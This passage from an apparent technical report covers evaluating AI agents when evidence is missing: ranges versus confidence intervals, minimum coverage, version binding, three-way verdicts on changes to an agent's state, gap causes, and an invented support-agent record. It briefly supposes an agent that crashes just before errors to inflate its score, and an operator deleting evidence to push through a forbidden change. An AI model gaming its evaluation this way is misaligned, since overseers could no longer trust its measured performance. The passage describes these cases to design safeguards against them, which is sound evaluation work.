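The range does limit the true rate when every case has a definite answer. In a separate study, Gao had agents handle 192 requests in a simulated shop, where each return either met three fixed conditions or did not. With complete records, 187 runs (97.4%) were successes. Gao then hid the evidence for 96 runs, which left 92 successes and 4 failures. The resulting range, from 92/192 to 188/192 (47.9% to 97.9%), contained the true rate.

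A confidence interval allows for the chance that the sample was unusually good or bad, and it narrows as the sample grows, whereas the range allows for missing verdicts and narrows only when somebody settles them. Suppose a random sample of 30 customer requests gave 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 results that better records could settle. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, the success rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 98%. With 3,000 requests in the same proportions, that span would shrink to about 75% to 94%. While one result in six remained unresolved, even a much larger sample could not narrow it beyond 76.7% to 93.3%.

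Operators may prefer to quote the share of decided cases that were correct. This is usually higher than the lowest possible share, which counts every undecided case as wrong, and it can be higher than the true share. Suppose an assessor samples 1,000 of the support agent's refund conversations. The logs are complete for 900, and the agent answered 873 of these correctly, which is 97%. The other 100 logs stop early because the agent crashed. If the specification requires 95% and the assessor drops the incomplete logs, the verdict is "met". But the true share could be anywhere from 87.3%, if the agent got all 100 wrong, to 97.3%, if it got them all right, so the correct verdict is "inconclusive". Crashes tend to happen in long, difficult conversations. If the agent got half of those 100 wrong, its true share would be 92.3%, below the required 95%.

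Dropping unresolved cases also rewards poor records, because an agent that crashes whenever it is about to make a mistake would have a perfect score on the decided cases. A specification can guard against this by setting a minimum coverage, the share of cases that are decided, as well as a minimum success rate.

The opposite error is to count unresolved cases as failures. When Gao hid the necessary fields in copies of all 192 shop records, a checker that ignored missing evidence marked every copy as a failure. Some of Gao's stored records also use a score of zero as a filler for unresolved results, so anyone who averaged the scores would count those results as failures.

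### Intact files, wrong labels

To test whether old conclusions remain usable, Gao chose six completed runs by their position in the schedule, before looking at the results, and damaged copies of each run's records in eight ways. This produced 48 altered sets of records. Gao did not rerun the agents, so only the assessor's evidence changed.

A common safeguard is to recompute each file's digital fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. Of 48 damaged views, this caught the 12 in which a file was missing or had the wrong contents. It accepted the other 36, in which every file matched its fingerprint but a link in the record was wrong. In some, the record pointed to a different version of the specification or the checking software. In others, it listed the evidence under the wrong run or the wrong random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events. Gao's full check, which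 also compares these links, rejected all 48 views and accepted them again once Gao had undone the damage.

The 36 misses show that intact files are not enough. If the support agent's refund results are labelled version 22 but come from version 21, a fingerprint of the results file will not reveal the error. Version binding has to cover the link between the result and the version, as well as the file. The misses do not show how often such faults occur in practice, because Gao chose the faults and designed the check that catches them.

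### What should follow an inconclusive verdict?

He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, apply three verdicts to single changes in an agent's stored state, such as its memories, beliefs and rules. Their software reads the record of a proposed change and runs a series of checks. It asks, for instance, whether an authorised person approved the change, and whether applying the listed edits to the old state really produces the new one. It then combines the answers:

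- invalid, if any check finds a violation
- indeterminate, if no check finds a violation but at least one lacks evidence
- valid, if every check passes

A change that adds an event to an agent's history is invalid if the event contradicts the authenticated record of what happened. If that record is missing, the change is indeterminate because there is nothing to check the event against.

If an indeterminate change could go live, an operator could get a forbidden change through by deleting the evidence against it. The rule He and Yu use prevents this by allowing only valid changes to go forward. The operator can supply the missing evidence for an indeterminate change and try again, whereas an invalid change remains rejected. A specification that uses an "inconclusive" verdict should likewise state whether the system may keep running until that verdict is resolved.

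A proven violation takes precedence over any amount of missing evidence, so a lost file cannot change the result from "invalid" to "indeterminate" when another check has already found a fault. An older part of Gao's software could return "unknown" when one part of a task had failed and another was unresolved. The same precedence applies to a whole specification, so a system that violates one requirement does not conform, even if the results for ten others are inconclusive.

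More evidence of the same kind may never resolve an indeterminate verdict. He and Yu prove this in much the same way as Zhao did for incomplete logs. They consider two changes that leave the agent in exactly the same state, one made by an authorised person and the other by an excluded person. An assessor who examines only the resulting state can avoid approving the unauthorised change by recording both as indeterminate, but then can never approve the authorised one. The assessor also needs a record of who authorised the change.

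He and Yu tested the software on 576 standard records they generated: 240 valid, 240 invalid and 96 indeterminate. The indeterminate ones lacked a required document, left it unclear which version of the agent was current, cited an unreachable source, or contained conflicting opinions from evaluators. The software gave the expected verdict every time. A test that measured only the similarity between the old and new states accepted 60% of the invalid changes and rejected 21% of the valid ones. It had no "indeterminate" verdict, so it could not classify any of the 96 indeterminate records correctly.

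The perfect score shows that the software follows its own rules on artificial records. He and Yu did not test it on live agents, and the similarity test was an easy comparison because it ignored authorisation. The software also treats a missing list of edits as an empty one, so it cannot tell whether there were no edits or the edits were not recorded.

### Sorting gaps by cause

An inconclusive verdict is useful only if somebody knows what to do about it, and that depends on why the evidence fell short.

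| Cause | Example | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never triggered | No fault occurred, so no rollback took place | Plant a fault or run a drill | Assessor, with the operator's help |
| Not observable | Nothing records which files the agent reads | Add a recorder before the next period, or narrow the claim | Operator |
| Record missing | The approval server's log for one day is gone | Look for a backup or a second record, and report the loss | Operator |
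| Evidence out of date | The privacy tests came before a new memory rule | Repeat the affected tests on the current version | Assessor |
| Requirement ambiguous | "Restores service promptly" has no time limit | Get a written ruling | Author of the specification |
| Out of scope | The agreement excludes the company's internal use | State the exclusion beside the verdict, or widen the scope | Whoever commissioned the assessment |

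An event that has happened too few times for a statistical verdict belongs with those that never happened, because both need more trials. A requirement that does not apply, such as a rule about email for a system that cannot send it, does not belong in the table. "Out of scope" means that the requirement applies but the assessor had no mandate or access to check it.

Confusing two causes of a gap wastes effort. If nothing records file access, another three months of observation will leave the same gap, but a gap caused by a single lost log may never recur.

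A gap can also have several causes, and the order in which they are fixed then matters. Suppose a rollback has never fired, the router does not record which version it sends customers to, and the specification sets no time limit. A drill would be premature because the assessor could not see the switch in the router's log and would not know how fast it had to be. The specification's author has to set the limit and the operator has to improve the log before a drill can show whether the rollback works as specified.

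While a ruling on an ambiguous requirement is pending, the assessor can give a verdict under each reading. Presgraves (2026) does something similar in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, which rates how far AI systems act on their own initiative. One rating depends on a debatable distinction between a system that acts from its own internal state and one that is only triggered by a timer. Presgraves states this distinction and gives the highest rating that a reader who rejects it could accept. Presgraves developed the rated system, so the rating is first-party evidence, but readers can see what it depends on.

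### A sample record

The following record and the support agent it describes are invented. The record covers versions 14 through 22 of the agent, which entered service one after another in September.

| Field | Test gate | Refund answers | Rollback | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Every new prompt passes the test gate before it serves customers | At least 95% of refund answers are correct | The system can restore the previous prompt within 24 hours of a fault | A person approves every refund above €200 |
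| Version | 14 to 22 | 22 | 22 | 14 to 22 |
| Observation | The model host's log shows that version 17 served customers for 40 minutes before its pass | The agent answered 294 of 300 held-out questions correctly | Accuracy never fell below the threshold, and nobody ran a drill | The bank lists 212 such refunds, and 205 match an approval |
| Verdict | Violated | Met | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
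| Uncertainty | The clocks of the two logs agree to within a second | The 95% confidence interval is 95.7% to 99.3% | No evidence either way | Between 0 and 7 refunds lacked approval |
| Gap | None | None | Never triggered | Record missing: the approval log for 14 September, the date of the other 7 refunds |
| Expiry condition | None for September; later prompts need their own check | Any change to the model, prompt, notes or refund policy | A drill or a real fault | Recovery of the missing log |

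The early release of version 17 shows that the system did not conform in September, whatever the other columns contain. It does not count against version 22, which passed the gate before release.

The refund verdict follows the same confidence-interval rule as AgentAssay. The whole interval lies above 95%, so the verdict is "met". If the limit had been 98%, the verdict from the same 294 correct answers would have been inconclusive.

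The requirement covers every refund, so 205 of 212 (96.7%) in the approval column is not enough to show that it was met. Seven refunds remain unexplained.

Each expiry condition specifies an event, because a date alone would miss any change the system made to itself before then. For an inconclusive verdict, the event is whatever would allow the assessor to reassess the system. A complete record would also give the date, the assessor's name, the exact revision of the specification and, as in EARL, whether a person or a program ran the test.

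### Correcting a verdict

Suppose that on 9 October the operator finds a backup of the missing approval log. It contains approvals for six of the seven refunds and proves that the other had none. The assessor should leave "inconclusive" in the September record and add a new entry with the date, the new evidence, the new verdict of "violated" and a reference to the old entry. The old entry stays readable, with a note that a later one supersedes it. Anyone who made a decision in September can then show what the assessor knew at the time.

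The new entry should also give the reason for the change. Here the old verdict was right given the evidence available. If the assessor had instead misread a time stamp, the old verdict would have been wrong from the start, and other verdicts based on the same reading would need checking. If the operator repairs the approval step in version 23, the September verdict needs no correction, because version 23 gets its own entry.

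In the AgentEval study, Gao had to correct a checker, a second program written separately to confirm the main software's verdicts. The checker required a receipt for every action that an agent chose, but refused actions leave no receipt, so it wrongly treated some records as unusable. Gao changed the rule, applied the new one to all 32 runs without repeating any of them, and kept both versions of the checker along with the results that changed. The correction changed six decisions about whether a record was usable, five of them for records that the main software had passed. Gao reported the correction, so readers can take into account that the two programs agree on all 30 completed runs only after a change made with the results in view.

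Tests and specifications need the same treatment as verdicts. Under W3C's ACT format, each new release of a test rule has a date or number and a reference to the previous release. A substantial change calls for a new rule with a new identifier, so that nobody confuses results from the old rule with results from the new one. He and Yu's design ties each change to the policy in force at the time, and later amendments to the policy do not alter the verdict on that change. Their software does not yet look up the old policy, so it relies on the user to supply the right one.

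For 30 of its 48 altered views, Gao's study also checked whether the original verdict could still be read. It was readable in the six where only the link to the checking software had changed. In the other 24, the software withheld the original verdict along with the current report. An assessor should therefore keep a signed copy of each verdict outside the system that stores the evidence.
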